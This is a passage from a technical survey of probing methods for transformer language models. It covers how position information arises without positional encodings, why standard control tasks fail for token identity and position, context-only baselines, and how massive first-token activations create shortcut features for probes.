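Var(o_m) = d²σ⁴ Σ f_v²

The sum equals 1/m when all the tokens differ. But if commas and "the" each make up 5 percent of a text, the sum can't stay below 0.005, so the variance stops falling at about the level it would have after 200 different tokens. When one token fills the whole text, the sum is 1 everywhere and the signal disappears. This must happen in any NoPos model without a start-of-text marker.

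The residual connection carries the position information past the feed-forward block, so Chi and colleagues leave the block out of their derivation. But the block also adds a vector of its own, which is another source of noise. If its weights have the same σ and it has 4d ReLU units, each coordinate of its output has a variance of about 0.19 at every position, about 500 times the variance of the attention output at position 256. After a complete layer, the length of the hidden state would then locate the tenth token at best to within about ten places.

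This may partly explain why the probe did worse at lower layers. Chi and colleagues instead suggest that the variances there are tiny, which makes the probe hard to optimise. Deeper layers might also make position readable in another way. ReLU activations are never negative, so the outputs of a random feed-forward block share an average vector. When the next attention layer averages over more tokens, the differences between these outputs shrink but the shared vector doesn't. Position could then affect the direction of the hidden state as well as its length.

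### What layer normalisation removes

Layer normalisation rescales every hidden state to the same length, so the next block can't use V(m) directly. What remains is a difference between coordinates. Let c_j be the amount by which the value and output matrices together stretch their input into coordinate j, which averages d²σ⁴ over all coordinates. Chi and colleagues show that the variance of coordinate j after normalisation is

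(mσ² + c_j) / (mσ² + d²σ⁴)

A coordinate whose c_j is exactly average has a variance of 1 at every position. If c_j is 10 percent above average, the variance falls from 1.10 at position 1 to 1.05 at position 256. One such coordinate is almost useless by itself, so a probe would have to combine many of them.

A linear probe can't use any of this information after the first attention block, even before normalisation. If we flip the sign of every input vector, the attention scores stay the same and every output flips its sign. Random vectors are as likely as their negatives, so any weighted sum of the coordinates averages zero at every position. A linear regression would have an R² of zero, and a linear classifier would do no better than guessing. A small nonlinear probe can still decode position from this hidden state. An untrained baseline tested only with a linear probe could therefore miss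 a good deal of position information, so experimenters should run the baseline with every class of probe that they use on the trained model.

### Similarity between nearby hidden states

Zuo, Guerzhoy and Guerzhoy (2025), in *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings*, propose that the useful signal is the similarity between hidden states, not their variance. Tokens 9 and 10 average over almost the same vectors, while tokens 1 and 10 have only one vector in common.

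The two accounts describe the same averaging. Under uniform attention, the covariance between a coordinate of the output at position i and the same coordinate at an earlier position j is d²σ⁴/i. Setting j = i gives the variance that Chi and colleagues derived. Dividing by the two standard deviations gives the expected cosine similarity:

cosine(o_i, o_j) ≈ √(j/i)

The output at position 10 has a cosine similarity of 0.95 with the output at position 9 and 0.32 with the output at position 1. Dawes and colleagues point out that this signal also becomes less distinct at later positions. Near position 1,000, outputs ten places apart share 99 percent of their terms and have a similarity of about 0.995. The signal's advantage is that RMSNorm, apart from its learned scale, changes only a vector's length and leaves cosine similarities unchanged. Dawes and colleagues also show that a wide feed-forward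 block with random weights keeps positive similarities in the same order. The next attention layer computes its scores from pairs of normalised states, so it receives the similarity pattern largely intact.

Zuo and colleagues tested this on six-layer NoPos models with 10.6 million parameters. They trained separate models to add numbers, reverse a string of digits, find a digit's index and reproduce a reordering. For each token, they took pairs of earlier positions and compared how similar each position was to the token. Their adjacency score is the share of pairs in which the nearer position is more similar, so random vectors score about 0.5. They also computed a version that measures how consistently the variance of the hidden states is ordered by position. The table averages their results over the four tasks.

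| Measure | Embeddings | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity, untrained | 0.49 | 0.98 | >0.99 | >0.99 | >0.99 | >0.99 | >0.99 |
| Similarity, trained | 0.54 | 0.89 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Variance, untrained | 0.49 | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Variance, trained | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.79 | 0.94 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.61 |

One random layer is enough to create both patterns. Training weakens both in the later layers, and it weakens the ordering by variance much more. However, the inputs had at most about 22 characters, and the averages at different positions are still easy to tell apart at that length.

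The pattern also depends on the standard deviation of the initial weights. When Zuo and colleagues raised it from 0.02 to 0.2, the first-layer similarity score fell from 0.97 to 0.55. The variance of the attention scores grows with the fourth power of this standard deviation, so the same change would raise the variance from 0.0079 to 79 in the model that Chi and colleagues used. Each token would then put most of its attention weight on a few others, and neighbouring tokens would no longer average over nearly the same vectors. An untrained baseline can therefore be far too low if its initial weights have the wrong standard deviation.

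To compare the signals directly, Zuo and colleagues trained four-layer MLPs to predict position in sequences of 32 random digits. One probe received the whole hidden state, another only its variance, and a third only its cosine similarity to the hidden state at the last position. They trained the probes on the digits 5 to 9 and tested them on 0 to 4. Cosine similarity gave the best predictions at almost every layer in both trained and untrained models. In the trained models, variance did worse than the whole hidden state at layers 2 to 6. In the untrained models, the whole hidden state did worst, and Zuo and colleagues conclude that these models contain no absolute position information.

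That conclusion conflicts with the result of Chi and colleagues, and it doesn't follow from the experiment. The variance is a function of the whole hidden state, so the whole state must contain at least as much information. The whole state probably scored low because the probe was trained on the digits 5 to 9 and tested on 0 to 4. A probe trained on the full vectors can learn directions specific to the training digits that don't help with the others. Chi and colleagues used random vectors, so their probe had no recurring tokens to learn.

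The comparison also favours cosine similarity because every sequence has 32 tokens, which makes similarity to the last token almost a direct measure of distance from the end. A probe that reads one hidden state has no access to the last position. Using only five digits also puts variance at a disadvantage. Because the digits repeat, the expected variance falls only from 28 to 23 percent of its initial value between positions 10 and 32, whereas it would fall from 10 to 3 percent if all the tokens were different. Repetition narrows the range of the similarities too, but their order can stay the same. The experiment supports the claim that similarity between hidden states is a strong positional signal, but it doesn't show that variance is a weak one in ordinary text.

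### Interpreting the difference

If a probe scores higher on the trained network than on untrained ones, and the gap exceeds the variation between random seeds, training made the property easier for that class of probe to read at that layer. This supports the claim that training added or preserved the information there. The gap doesn't show that the network uses the information, and it may come from a by-product of training, such as the extreme activations that many trained models develop at the first token.

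Whether a probe finds a difference between a trained network and an untrained one can depend on the choice of probe. For example, an untrained model with d = 768 and 512 positions might draw its token and position vectors at random with equal variance, then add them to form its first hidden state. A linear classifier can use the position vectors as its weights. The right position then scores about 20 standard deviations above a typical wrong one, so the classifier is almost always correct on the untrained network.

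A linear regression does much worse, because random vectors have no order along which position could rise. With unlimited training data, random-matrix theory gives an R² of 1 − g, where g is the solution of

g = 1 / (1 + (d/L) / (1 + g))

For these sizes, g and R² are both 0.5. In Lequeu and colleagues' trained model with learned position vectors, R² was 0.99 after the first layer, so training made position much more readable by regression. Training could not improve the classification score and could even lower it, because trained position vectors resemble their neighbours and are easier to confuse. Both results would be correct, since training arranged the positions in order without making them more distinct.

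When a probe scores about the same on the trained and untrained networks, it may be unable to detect what training changed. *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) probed a transformer trained to design molecules. A linear probe for drug-likeness scored 0.586 on the trained network and 0.581 on an untrained one, and for every other property the two networks' scores were within 0.036 of each other. Yet only the trained network could generate useful molecules. The paper concludes that the probes were insensitive to what training had accomplished.

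A network can also learn to use information that its architecture supplies from the start. Dawes and colleagues studied models that alternate sliding-window layers with global layers that have no position signal. Before training, the sliding-window outputs at two positions k tokens apart already have a similarity of about 1 − k/w, where w is the window size, wherever the positions are in the text. The attention scores in the global layers still depend only weakly on distance, because the random query and key matrices are unrelated. Training aligns these matrices, and the scores become higher for recent tokens. Training also strengthens the similarity pattern, but the larger change is in how the next layer uses it, which a probe that tests only for the pattern's presence would miss.

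A trained network can score lower than an untrained one and still use the information being probed. The models of Zuo and colleagues had lower adjacency scores after training, although most of them solved more than 90 percent of test problems in tasks that require position. A trained network may need position in only a few layers, or in a form that takes up less of the hidden state. Earlier layers may also have already used position to compute something else, so later layers no longer need it.

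## Control tasks, and why the standard one fails here

Unlike an untrained baseline, which changes the network, a control task keeps the network and replaces the labels with random ones, to measure how much the probe can learn by memorising. Hewitt and Liang introduced the method for grammatical properties, and it is still common in work on them, for example in *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) and *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space* (2026). *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists it first among its standards for probing research. But for token identity the result can be zero for every network, and for position the method compares two different properties.

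### How the control task works

For part-of-speech tagging, the control task gives each word type one of 45 tags at random, and every occurrence of the word keeps that tag regardless of context. "Dog" might be a preposition throughout the data and "of" an adverb. Hewitt and Liang drew the random tags in proportion to their frequency in the real data, so that the two tasks have similar label frequencies. They trained the same kind of probe on both tasks and subtracted:

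selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

The probe has to recognise each word to give its random tag, and for a word that never appeared in training it can only guess. The highest possible control accuracy is therefore the share of test tokens whose types occurred in training, plus chance accuracy on the rest.

The table repeats the earlier accuracies for ELMo's first layer and adds selectivity, both in percent. It also includes a rank-10 linear probe, which must compress the hidden state to ten numbers before choosing a tag.

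| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear, rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| MLP, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

Hewitt and Liang conclude that probes with the usual settings, such as full-rank matrices or hundreds of hidden units, are much larger than they need to be. Linear probes were the most selective and needed no tuning, but they may not always be enough. At finding the word that each word depends on grammatically, a two-layer MLP tuned for selectivity scored 92.8 percent, compared with 91.0 percent for the best comparable linear method.

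They also used selectivity to compare layers. From ELMo's first layer to its second, the linear probe's accuracy on real tags fell slightly, from 97.2 to 96.6 percent, but its selectivity rose from 26.0 to 31.4, so its control accuracy must have fallen from 71.2 to 65.2 percent. They attribute the difference to the probe using word identity, which is easier to read from the first layer, as a shortcut to the part of speech. A study of grammar can subtract the control accuracy to correct for this shortcut, but in a study of token identity, that accuracy is already a rough measurement of the target.

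### Permuting token labels

When the target is token identity, the real label is already a function of the token type. The simplest control with the same set of labels permutes them, giving each vocabulary entry another entry's label. We can work out the result from the definition without running an experiment.

Let π(v) be the new label of vocabulary entry v. A softmax probe has a row of weights w_v and a bias b_v for each label v. Any probe for the real task can be turned into a probe for the control task by moving each w_v and b_v to position π(v). For every hidden state, the new probe gives π(v) the same probability that the old one gave v, so the cross-entropy is the same on every example. The usual penalty on large weights is also the same, because it doesn't depend on the order of the rows. The best probe for the control task is therefore the best probe for the real task with its rows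 reordered, and selectivity is zero. Two training runs may still differ slightly because of their random starting weights.

Suppose "cat", "dog" and "the" have the real labels 1, 2 and 3, and a probe without biases has the rows (2, 0), (0, 2) and (−1, −1). Their control labels are 2, 3 and 1. Moving each token's row to the position of its control label gives (−1, −1), (2, 0) and (0, 2). The table shows both probes on one hidden state for each token.

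| Token | Hidden state | Real scores for 1, 2, 3 | Answer | Control scores for 1, 2, 3 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | (1, 0.2) | 2.0, 0.4, −1.2 | 1, right | −1.2, 2.0, 0.4 | 2, right |
| dog | (0.9, 0.6) | 1.8, 1.2, −1.5 | 1, wrong | −1.5, 1.8, 1.2 | 2, wrong |
| the | (−0.8, −0.5) | −1.6, −1.0, 1.3 | 3, right | 1.3, −1.6, −1.0 | 1, right |

Like the real probe, the control probe mistakes "dog" for "cat", and both score two out of three. Their scores would also match if the hidden states were perfectly separated or pure noise. The same is true of an MLP probe, because we can reorder the rows of its last layer. Measuring bits instead of accuracy doesn't help, since Voita and Titov's online code depends only on the probabilities of the correct labels, which are the same for both probes.

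*Amnesic Probing* (2020) points out that a probe solves a part-of-speech control task by memorising words, so removing the directions the control classifier uses also removes the ability to distinguish arbitrary words.

Pimentel and colleagues proposed a replacement for control tasks that has the same problem with token identity. They compare the information in the hidden state h with the information in some function c(h) of it, and call the difference the gain:

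gain = I(z; h) − I(z; c(h))

In their experiments, c(h) is the word type. If the target z is also the word type, c(h) determines z, so the gain is zero.

The permutation argument requires a probe with a separate, freely trained row for each label, which the linear map from hidden states to embeddings doesn't have. After a permutation, the map would have to send the hidden states of "cat" to the embedding of "dog", and so on for 50,000 arbitrary pairs. A map with 590,000 weights can't fit all of these, so its control score should be much lower than its real one. A large gap between the two scores would show that the map relies on a regular relationship between hidden states and embeddings.

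### Position as a class and as a number

If we apply the standard control task literally to position, each word type gets a random position as its label, so "the" might be labelled 212 wherever it appears. The probe then needs token identity for the control task and position for the real task, so selectivity only compares how readable the two properties are. At the input to a RoPE model, a large enough probe would get nearly every control label right but do no better than guessing on position, so its selectivity would be close to −100 points. In GPT-2's first hidden state, such a probe could do well on both tasks and have a selectivity near zero. We couldn't tell from either number whether the position probe had memorised anything.

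A closer analogue assigns the random labels to positions. If every token at position 1 gets the label 212, every token at position 2 gets the label 87, and so on without repeats, the argument about reordered rows applies again, so a classifier is as accurate on the permuted positions as on the real ones.

Its mean error does change, however. The earlier probe over 512 positions gives answers spread evenly within five places of the truth, with a mean error of 2.7 places. With permuted labels it is still right one time in 11, but its mean error rises to about 155 places because neighbouring positions now have labels that are 171 apart on average. This increase shows only that the probe confuses positions with their neighbours, though it could be mistaken for strong selectivity.

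Permuting the labels of a regression changes the task itself, because it destroys the order the regression relies on. Suppose one coordinate of the hidden state equals the position, and there are four positions. A regression on the real labels 1, 2, 3 and 4 has an R² of 1. If we change the labels to 3, 1, 4 and 2, their correlation with the coordinate is zero, and so is R², even though a classifier could still tell the four positions apart.

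More generally, suppose that position varies along k independent directions and nothing else interferes. Averaged over all permutations of L positions, the regression's R² is then

k / (L − 1)

For 512 positions and three directions, this is 0.006. With 511 directions it is 1, because the regression has enough freedom to fit any labelling. A regression can therefore be selective for position, and its selectivity shows whether the network arranges positions in order or just gives each a different vector. In the earlier example of an untrained model with random position vectors, R² was 0.5. It would be about 0.5 for permuted labels too, because random vectors have no order.

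### Random labels that many tokens share

Hewitt and Liang's own controls map thousands of word types to 45 tags. Because many words share a label, these controls are not permutations, and reordering rows can't turn one task into the other. With a many-to-one control like this for token identity, selectivity isn't automatically zero, but the result is hard to interpret.

Let a be the accuracy of an identity probe. We could solve the control task by taking the probe's answer and looking up that token's random label. This gives the right label whenever the token is right, and with K equally common labels it is also right by luck in about one case in K when the token is wrong:

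control accuracy = a + (1 − a)/K

If a is 60 percent and K is 45, the control accuracy is 60.9 percent. A probe flexible enough to learn this lookup would do at least as well on the control as on the real task, no matter how well the network encodes identity.

A linear probe often can't learn the lookup, because it has only one row of weights for each shared label. Suppose four tokens have the hidden states (1, 1), (−1, −1), (1, −1) and (−1, 1). A linear probe with four labels can identify all of them. If the control task gives one label to the first two tokens and another to the last two, no straight line separates the groups. The best linear probe then gets three of the four right, so its selectivity is 25 points. If the random draw had grouped (1, 1) with (1, −1) instead, a line would separate the groups and selectivity would be zero.

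The number of token types also matters. A linear classifier with d inputs can usually fit a random split of up to about 2d points into two groups, or about 1,500 points for d = 768. With a vocabulary of 50,000, a linear probe would do poorly on a control that randomly splits the token types this way, even if it could identify every token perfectly. The high selectivity would reflect the size of the vocabulary, not the quality of the identity probe.

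Barez and colleagues describe the control task more loosely, as assigning random labels to inputs, and don't mention that every occurrence of a word must share its label. If each occurrence gets its own random label, nothing the probe memorises in training helps on new text, so its accuracy on the control task is at chance. Selectivity is then the probe's margin above chance on the real task, which the experimenter already knew. Hewitt and Liang distinguish their method from giving each occurrence its own random label.

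### Control accuracy also depends on the network

Control tasks rest on the assumption that a score on random labels reflects the probe alone. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) tested this on GPT-2 in *Probing via Prompting*. They used a logistic regression (a linear probe), an MLP, and a method without a separate classifier, which places 200 trained vectors before the text to get GPT-2 itself to output the part of speech. They ran all three on the trained network and on one with random weights. The table gives accuracy in percent.

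| Method | Trained, real tags | Trained, random tags | Random weights, real tags | Random weights, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 94.28 | 74.48 | 13.14 | 7.66 |
| MLP | 94.01 | 69.58 | 47.89 | 45.71 |
| Logistic regression | 89.56 | 48.75 | 38.84 | 35.76 |
| Most common tag | 12.58 | 6.58 | 12.58 | 6.58 |

On the trained network, prompting had the highest control accuracy and so the lowest selectivity. That would make it the worst of the three at separating what the network encodes from what the probe learns. But on the random network it learned almost nothing, which suggests the opposite. Li and colleagues resolve the contradiction by rejecting the assumption that control accuracy depends only on the probe. If it did, prompting's control accuracy should have stayed near 74 percent on the random network, but it fell to 7.66 percent.

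The prompting result is weaker evidence because prompting runs through the network's own layers, so randomising them also breaks the method. The MLP and the logistic regression are separate from the network, so their drops of 24 and 13 points support the objection more directly.

Random weights can raise control accuracy as well as lower it. Hewitt and Liang put an untrained recurrent network on top of ELMo's trained word embeddings, and the linear probe's control accuracy was 75.7 percent, higher than at either trained layer. Li and colleagues reset all of GPT-2's parameters, including its embeddings, and trained their probes for only one pass through the data. These differences may explain why random weights lowered control accuracy in their study. In both studies, control accuracy depended on how easily the probe could recognise words in the hidden state.

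Selectivity is still useful for comparing two probes on the same hidden states. When it differs between layers or networks, the difference may come from performance on the real task, how easily a probe can read word identity, or both. Reporting real-task and control-task accuracy separately avoids this ambiguity.

### Controls that do work

A useful control blocks the information the probe is supposed to read but leaves a suspected shortcut available. For a position probe, the obvious shortcut is token identity. We can test for it by shuffling the position labels among all occurrences of the same token. The start-of-text marker keeps its label because it is always at position 1, but one occurrence of "the" may get the label of another. A probe trained on these labels can learn where each token usually appears but not the position of a particular occurrence, so its score measures what token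 identity contributes.

For an identity probe, the shuffle instead exchanges token labels among hidden states at the same position. The control probe can then learn only which tokens are common at each position. Neither shuffle forces selectivity to be zero, because the new labels are no longer a fixed renaming of the old ones.

Another way to detect memorising is to train a position regression on some positions and test it on others. With random position vectors, the R² of 0.5 would disappear on the held-out positions, since the vectors for known positions contain no information about the rest. If the network arranges positions in order, the regression should still work. Holding out blocks from the middle of the range is fairer than holding out the end, because a regression may fit a curve well between known positions but fail beyond them. This test doesn't work for a classifier, which has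 no trained weights for positions missing from the training set.

Splitting the data by token type, as described earlier, also guards against memorising, both for position probes and for the map to embeddings. The split needs many types on each side, and the experiment by Zuo and colleagues had only five digits on each, which is too few.

Sometimes the experimenter can remove the shortcut from the data. *Shifting Mechanisms* placed objects at random, which removed the shortcut for the list-position probe. It also prevented a second probe, which predicted the object from the same hidden state out of 82 possibilities, from relying on position. In the nested-bracket task in *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026), a probe could predict nesting depth from a simple count, because depth equals the number of opening brackets minus the number of closing ones. A follow-up experiment therefore probed for *which*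 brackets were open, at places where the count gave no information about the answer.

### Baselines that see only the input

The simplest input-only baseline predicts the label from the token alone. *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space* includes one by running its probe on the layer-0 embeddings. Pimentel and colleagues formalized the same comparison as a gain, which measures how much the hidden state reveals about the label beyond what the token does. For dependency labels, which describe the grammatical relation between two words, they estimated that BERT's hidden states contained at most 12 percent more information than the word types alone. The gain is zero for token identity, but it works for position.

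A baseline with only the current token may still be too weak. Kunz and Kuhlmann (2020), in *Classifier Probes May Just Learn from Linear Context Features*, trained probes to predict a word's neighbours from its hidden state in BERT. The probes were MLPs with 64 hidden units, trained on 43,124 examples to choose among 8,282 word types. Accuracy peaked at 62.3 percent for the next word (at layer 3) and 51.2 percent for the previous word (at layer 2). At layer 0, where the hidden state contains no information from other words, accuracy was 6 to 12 percent. Accuracy reached 24.2 percent for words two places away and 14.7 percent for words three places away.

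Kunz and Kuhlmann therefore propose a "context-only hypothesis", that a probe may succeed using only the identities of the neighbouring words. They argue that anyone who claims to have found grammatical structure in a hidden state should first be able to reject this hypothesis. A control task can't reject it, because the task gives each word a random label that its neighbours don't help predict. A probe that uses neighbours on the real task would therefore also have high selectivity. Beating the layer-0 embeddings isn't enough either, because those contain no information about the neighbours.

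Kunz and Kuhlmann also tested whether restricting the probe helps. If grammatical structure is easy to read from BERT's sixth layer, a probe trained on little data should do better on that layer than on the embeddings. On dependency labels, the embeddings did better with up to 1,024 training examples, and the sixth layer overtook them only with more. Kunz and Kuhlmann suspect that words are easier to memorise from the embeddings, which helps with simple cases such as "the" before a noun. A small probe or a small training set therefore doesn't rule out shortcuts.

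How serious the hypothesis is for identity and position depends on the target:

- **Token identity.** A probe can name a predictable token from its neighbours even if the layer has lost it, a risk that the masked models of Voita and colleagues illustrate.
- **Absolute position.** In windows that start at random points in long documents, a few neighbouring words reveal very little about the index. The hypothesis is a weak explanation for a low error there.
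- **Position within a sentence.** Here the hypothesis is a serious rival, because neighbouring punctuation and function words are strong cues, as in the RoPE encoder of Lequeu and colleagues.

We can test whether a probe relies only on neighbouring tokens by training a second classifier directly on those tokens, say the three on each side. If the probe on the hidden state does clearly better, it must use something beyond those six tokens, unless the second classifier was too small or had too little data to learn from them. For token identity, the second classifier must not be given the middle token. Kunz and Kuhlmann doubt that any baseline can show that a hidden state encodes linguistic structure while so little is known about what it contains. The claim about identity and position is narrower, and a baseline that is given all the neighbouring tokens in the window is a fair test of it.

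### Position as a shortcut to something else

Position can also be the shortcut in a probe for another property. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) copied each hidden state from a model's written reasoning into a run in which the same model had to answer at once. They labelled the state "recovering" if this run gave the correct answer, and "failed" otherwise. They trained a linear probe to predict the label from the state alone, and tested it on questions it had not been trained on. They repeated this for 25 reasoning tasks in LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B.

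Earlier states recover the answer more often than later ones, so a probe could do well by identifying a state's position and predicting the usual success rate there. Mehrafarin and Konstas trained two control probes to check for this. The *origin control* gives all states at a position the same random label, while keeping the overall success rate. The *within-position control* shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, so each position keeps its own success rate.

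The table gives the average AUROC at one late layer of each model. AUROC is the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen recovering state higher than a randomly chosen failed one, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Model | Real labels | Origin control | Within-position control |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.1 8B, layer 29 | 0.836 | 0.615 | 0.552 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, layer 25 | 0.796 | 0.599 | 0.532 |

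The origin control is Hewitt and Liang's method with positions in place of word types. It works here because the target is not position. A linear probe scores about 0.6 on it, so the probe can partly learn an arbitrary division of positions into two groups.

The within-position control is the better test of the shortcut, even though its scores are lower. Suppose half the states are at an early position, where 60 percent recover, and half are at a late position, where 20 percent do. With labels shuffled within each position, a probe that reads position perfectly has an AUROC of 0.71, because it can't separate states at the same position. In the origin control, the same probe would reach 1.0 if the two positions had different labels. The origin control therefore measures how well the probe can memorise positions, while the within-position control measures how much position helps with the real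 labels. A real success rate may also change smoothly along the text, which is easier for a linear probe to learn than random labels.

The gap between the real and within-position scores averaged 0.284 for LLaMA and 0.263 for Qwen, and it was positive for all 50 probes. It was only 0.042 for one Qwen probe, which scored 0.524 on its task, hardly better than guessing. On average, position explains little of the probes' success.

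The shuffle also breaks the link between the labels and everything else that differs between states at the same position. For instance, some questions may be easier, and a probe that detected them would do well on the real labels and badly on the control. Shuffling labels only among states of the same question would test for that. The written reasoning also varies in length, so states at the same position from the start can be at different distances from the end, and a probe could still benefit from detecting how close a state is to the final answer. A second control could shuffle labels among states at the same distance from the end.

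## Extreme activation values and other shortcut features

The shortcuts considered so far come from the text or from the way the experimenter labelled it. A trained transformer can also create shortcuts in its hidden states. In many language models, one or two coordinates of the first token's hidden state reach values thousands of times the typical size. A probe can use these values to recognise the first token without any other information about position.

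### Where massive activations occur

Sun, Chen and colleagues named these values in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024). They call a value massive if its magnitude exceeds 100 and is at least about 1,000 times the median magnitude at that layer. The table gives three of their examples.

| Model | Largest value | Median | Coordinates | Tokens affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 2,622 | 0.2 | 1415, 2533 | First token; first full stop or newline |
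| Llama-2-13B | 1,264 | 0.4 | 2100, 4743 | First token only |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 7,100 | 0.3 | 2070, 3398 | First token, delimiters, some words such as "and" and "of" |

GPT-2 and MPT also have massive activations only at the first token. In every model, massive activations occur at the same coordinates regardless of the text. A short sentence in Llama-2-7B produces about 40,000 values per layer, of which at most four are massive. These massive values appear abruptly after the second layer and stay nearly constant until layer 30 of 32.

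The values also vary little from text to text. Over 100 sequences, the largest one in Llama-2-7B averaged 2,557, with a standard deviation of 141. When Sun, Chen and colleagues replaced the massive activations with their averages, the model's accuracy on five tasks went from 68.95 to 68.94 percent. When they set the activations to zero, it fell to 36.75 percent. The model's accuracy evidently depends on these values being present, but hardly at all on their exact size.

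Massive activations affect a probe's input at only a handful of tokens, while *outlier features* are coordinates with moderately large values at many tokens. By an earlier definition, an outlier feature exceeds 6 in magnitude at more than 6 percent of tokens and in more than a quarter of the layers. Llama-2-7B has 10 such features and Llama-2-13B has 25, none of which have massive activations.

### How the first token gets its spike

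Because the first token can attend only to itself, the attention block reduces to a fixed linear map there:

Attn(h) = Wh

where W is the sum over heads of each head's value matrix multiplied by its output matrix. For later tokens, the output also depends on the rest of the text. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, argue that this map consistently steers the first token towards a direction that an early feed-forward block amplifies.

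The feed-forward block in Llama and Qwen computes two projections of its input, passes one of them through a smooth gate called SiLU, and multiplies the two together. For large positive inputs, SiLU returns nearly the same number. If it does so for the whole vector, each output coordinate k is a quadratic function of the normalised input h. In the coordinates that spike, a single direction s accounts for most of this function:

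FFN(h)_k ≈ λ_k (s · h)²

In Llama-2-7B, h has a length of about 64. A vector unrelated to s typically has a cosine similarity of about 1/64 with it, so (s · h)² is about 1. A cosine similarity of 0.5 would give 1,024, so modest alignment with s is enough to make the output about a thousand times larger. The spiking coordinates share nearly the same s, which explains why they spike together and in nearly fixed proportions. The residual stream carries the values forward until a late block adds values of similar size and opposite sign.

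Sun, Canziani and colleagues also placed every vocabulary entry at the start of a text. In Llama-2-7B, 31,887 of 32,000 tokens triggered the spike, and the share was at least 98.4 percent in all seven Llama and Qwen models they tested. Most of the tokens that didn't trigger it were rare characters whose embeddings had barely moved from their initial values. Few of the tokens that triggered the spike at the start also did so at later positions. The spike is therefore a response to being first, even though RoPE adds no position vector to the hidden state.

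Two later papers refine this account. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) traces the spike in Qwen3-4B to the seventh layer. There, the normalisation before the feed-forward block enlarges the first token's vector more than the others, and the feed-forward block then does most of the amplifying. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) disputes the assumption that SiLU passes its input through nearly unchanged. That assumption held approximately in only one of the paper's six models. The paper attributes the spike to one coordinate of the feed-forward block's input.

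In Llama-3.2-1B this is coordinate 894. For the first token of one random sequence, its value was 8.8, while every other coordinate was below 2 in magnitude. Mao and colleagues then gave the feed-forward block random vectors, which produced massive outputs when the largest value was in coordinate 894 but not when it was in coordinate 0 or 1742. Their mathematics still gives quadratic growth when the input coordinate is very large, so the two accounts differ less about the result than about how it arises. The random-vector experiment tests only the feed-forward block, so it doesn't show how the first token acquires its large value in coordinate 894.

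### Exceptions to the first-token rule

Full stops and newlines can reach the same state in a different way. According to Sun, Canziani and colleagues, the embeddings of these delimiters align closely with the learned scale of the early normalisation layers, which makes their normalised vectors unusually long. In many heads, the delimiter then attends mostly to itself, much as the first token must, and this leads to the same amplification.

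In Mistral-7B, the spike can occur at the first full stop instead of the first token, as Oh, Shin and Oh (2024) found in *House of Cards*. When they put a start-of-text marker at the beginning, the spike moved from the full stop to the marker. When they put the marker after the full stop, both had spikes. Sun, Chen and colleagues had listed Mistral-7B among the models that spike at the first token, perhaps because their input began with such a marker. In Llama-2, the spike depends on the starting position and not on the marker. The same large value can therefore indicate position in one model and token identity in another.

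Another exception occurs when a text opens with several copies of one token. In a RoPE model without a start-of-text marker, these copies all have the same hidden state, as explained earlier. If the first copy has a spike, so do the others, and a probe that relies on the spike would label them all as first.

Some designs nearly eliminate the spikes. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained Llama-style models with 7 billion parameters, in which the largest value was 3,818 with the usual normalisation. Also normalising each block's output lowered it to 520, and a variant that normalised only queries and keys at the input lowered it to 92. Neither change made the models worse at predicting text. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) reports a change that failed: models with 160 and 290 million parameters were given a separate, protected channel for their output, and the first-token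 spike formed again inside it. Checking each model for spikes is therefore safer than inferring their presence from its design.

### What a spike does to a position probe

In a model such as Llama-2-13B, a threshold on one coordinate perfectly separates the first token from all later ones. A linear probe trained to make this distinction will score 100 percent, and an experimenter might conclude that the layer encodes position.

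The same threshold is nearly useless for locating a token among L positions. The probe gets the first token right and has to guess among the remaining L − 1 places, so its accuracy is

1/L + ((L − 1)/L) × 1/(L − 1) = 2/L

This is only 1/L more than guessing.

| Measure, L = 512 | Guessing | With the spike |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| Mean error, guessing the midpoint | 128 places | 127.5 places |
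| R² of a linear regression | 0 | 0.006 |
| Information about position | 0 bits | 0.02 of 9 bits |

Coarse classes make this weakness harder to see. Suppose half the examples come from the first ten positions and half from later ones. A probe that uses only the spike scores 55 percent, because it identifies one in ten of the early tokens and classifies all the later ones correctly. With two early positions instead of ten, it would score 75 percent, although it still could not tell the second token from the five-hundredth.

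In Llama-2-7B, the first full stop or newline may also have a spike. A probe that predicts "position 1" whenever there is a spike would misplace that token, perhaps by dozens of positions. A spike after the first position also indicates that the token is probably a delimiter and that no earlier delimiter had a spike. An identity probe might therefore recognise the first full stop in a text more easily than the second, for reasons that have little to do with how the layer stores full stops.

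### How one value distorts the rest

Experimenters often standardise each coordinate before fitting a probe, by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Suppose that one coordinate has a value of 3,000 at one token in 100 and a standard deviation of about 1 among the others. Its overall standard deviation is then

3,000 × √(0.01 × 0.99) ≈ 300

After standardisation, the 99 ordinary tokens differ in this coordinate by only about 0.003. A probe would need a weight 300 times larger to use these differences, and the usual penalty on squared weights would then be 90,000 times larger for that weight. The probe therefore effectively can't use any information about ordinary tokens in that coordinate. Dividing by the interquartile range instead avoids this, because a single extreme value barely changes that range.

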